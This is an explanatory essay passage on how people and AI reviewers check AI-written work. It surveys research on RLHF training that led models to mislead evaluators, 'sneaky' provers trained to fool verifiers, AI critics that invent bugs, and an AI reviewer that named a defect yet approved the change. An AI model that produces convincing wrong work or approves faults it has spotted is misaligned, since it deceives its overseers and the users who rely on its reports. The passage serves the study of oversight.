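The clerk could read every line of the program and still miss the double payment, because finding it takes programming skill and time. The evidence is all in the program's text, whereas a fake invoice can't be judged from its text alone.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, give a definition of checkable work. They call such work "legible", which is a stronger condition than the legibility requirement, since a person can understand a text without being able to judge it. Let $v(x, z)$ be the checker's verdict on a solution $z$ to a problem $x$, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. A helpful AI's solutions, $h(x)$, are checkable if two things are true of every problem:

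$$h(x) \text{ is correct and } v(x, h(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{if } z \text{ is wrong, then } v(x, z) = 0$$

The second condition covers any wrong solution that a similar AI could write, including one written to mislead. A checker who approves every tidy-looking program may meet the first condition by accepting all the good ones, but will fail the second. No real checker meets either condition perfectly, so experiments measure how close people and models come.

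### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In 2024, the most popular way to finish training a chatbot was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, whether or not they are right.

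Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF.

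| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Predicted judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

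Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing simple tests because evaluators relied on such tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. The programs also became more tangled, which made evaluators depend more on their tests. Unlike a fake invoice, which fails if the clerk can't follow it, a faulty program may be more likely to get through if the reviewer can't follow it and approves it after a few quick tests.

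An automated check did no better. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The detector was little better than guessing on programs from their own model.

The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* disputes how realistic the original study's training was. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never received the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could improve mainly by becoming more persuasive. When the critics supplied full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, RLHF raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

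The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training would have the same effect. It is better evidence of what can happen when whoever gives the rewards can't check the work.

### People and an AI critic on the same bugs

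*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI reviewers on code with known faults. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The AI reviewers were ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques.

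Both AI reviewers caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the researchers had asked contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to people lacking relevant knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works. The human reviewers were typical of OpenAI's contractors, so more skilled programmers might have caught more bugs.

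The AI reviewers also invented bugs and complained about minor issues far more often than people did. These false alarms can do harm. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes misjudged an answer after reading about a problem that didn't exist.

In a further test, people started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. On naturally occurring bugs, these teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT but more than people alone. People therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms rather than by finding what the AI had missed. Contractors often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own.

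Starting from the AI's list may discourage people from looking further. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the places it pointed to. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones. Even developers given a review that listed every planted fault saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

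A clerk who reads the AI's comments first is not an independent second check. The clerk could keep the two checks separate by reviewing the program before reading the comments, though this would take longer.

Extra research doesn't reliably correct a reviewer's trust in an AI either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI's answers were usually but not always correct. After researching the answers online, people became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading the AI's arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

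Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with an AI outperformed either people or AI alone. They think part of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. That advantage shrinks as models come to know more than the people checking them.

### Training an AI to write checkable solutions

A reviewer can reject AI-written work that is too hard to check, even if it is readable. Kirchner and colleagues showed that developers can train a model to meet this standard.

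In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get grade-school maths problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

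The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover earned rewards for solutions that convinced the verifier, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training in the next round so that the same mistakes would no longer fool it.

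To test whether the solutions had also become easier for people to check, the researchers collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution. People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training progressed, and by the end they judged them as well as they did the original model's solutions. But this training raised the model's accuracy only about half as much as training on correctness alone had, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

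The verifier, like the wardens tested by Wachowiak and colleagues, suggests that a checker can be useful even when it is weaker than the AI it checks. A verifier as large as the prover gave worse results. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. A very small verifier also failed, perhaps because it couldn't judge the solutions at all.

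In a pilot study, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, as the solutions became better at fooling the verifier. If that is right, faults that get past a small model also tend to get past people. A small model could then stand in for human reviewers during training, but it would add little as a second reviewer alongside a person, because it would tend to miss the same faults. The pilot is poor evidence, however, because it had only ten participants, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers.

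The method also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tried it only on simple maths. They suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite the solution for the checker. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tested this idea and made solutions easier to check without reducing accuracy. It does not yet report measurements of human understanding.

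### Whether people and AI overlook the same faults

As with the mail filter and the clerk, the two reviewers' separate miss rates don't determine how many faults get past both. If people approve 48% of wrong programs, as they did after RLHF in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and an AI reviewer approves 20% (an invented figure), anywhere from none to 20% of wrong programs could pass both checks. At 20%, the human check would add no protection, because people would approve every wrong program the AI reviewer missed.

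Recent studies of software projects suggest that people and AI often look for different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that AI agents follow when working on a project. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. About 25% of human comments were about something missing from the file, compared with 5% of AI comments. Formatting accounted for 3% of human comments and 19% of AI comments.

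Three AI reviewers in the study then received the same changes and access to the whole project. The best one reproduced only 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The scoring was strict and gave the AI no credit for valid concerns that people had missed. The result is good evidence against dropping the human reviewer, but it doesn't show how much the AI adds.

The AI may lack facts that the person has, which is one of the six conditions that determine how well a guardian performs. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers reported that AI reviewers made mistakes because the reviewers lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. The AI reviewing the payment program might not have been told that one supplier always sends invoices in two formats. The clerk knows this but might not see how the program would handle them.

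An AI reviewer can also notice a fault and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude models software changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, a model named a specific concern about how the software would work but approved the change. At its high-effort setting, one model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong changes, naming the defect in 16 of them. The model may have judged that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. A clerk who reads the comments as well as the verdict could still catch such a fault.

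But people don't act on every comment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. These figures show that an AI's warning often leads to no change in the code, but they don't show how many of the rejected suggestions were wrong.

OpenAI designed its own code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would then miss more faults. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They judge a comment worthwhile when

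$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the extra harm from a false alarm. If a real bug costs an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five, the reviewer should comment only when $p$ is above about 23%. For a program that makes payments, $S$ is much larger, so the clerk should want to hear about less likely faults too.

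OpenAI's code-writing AI and its AI reviewer use the same underlying model, so they could share blind spots. Code authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written code and 53% of those on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but when they limited its computing budget, its ability to find known faults fell faster on AI-written code. They treat code review as one layer of defence among several. In AI control, the field concerned with supervising AI systems that may not be trustworthy, monitors catch many harmful actions but not all.

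They also warn that teams may treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. If the clerk reads less carefully because the second AI found nothing, more faults could get through than if the clerk had checked alone. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on this kind of over-reliance and on reviewers' fatigue. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer on average to close. An AI reviewer may therefore add work for the people it is meant to help.
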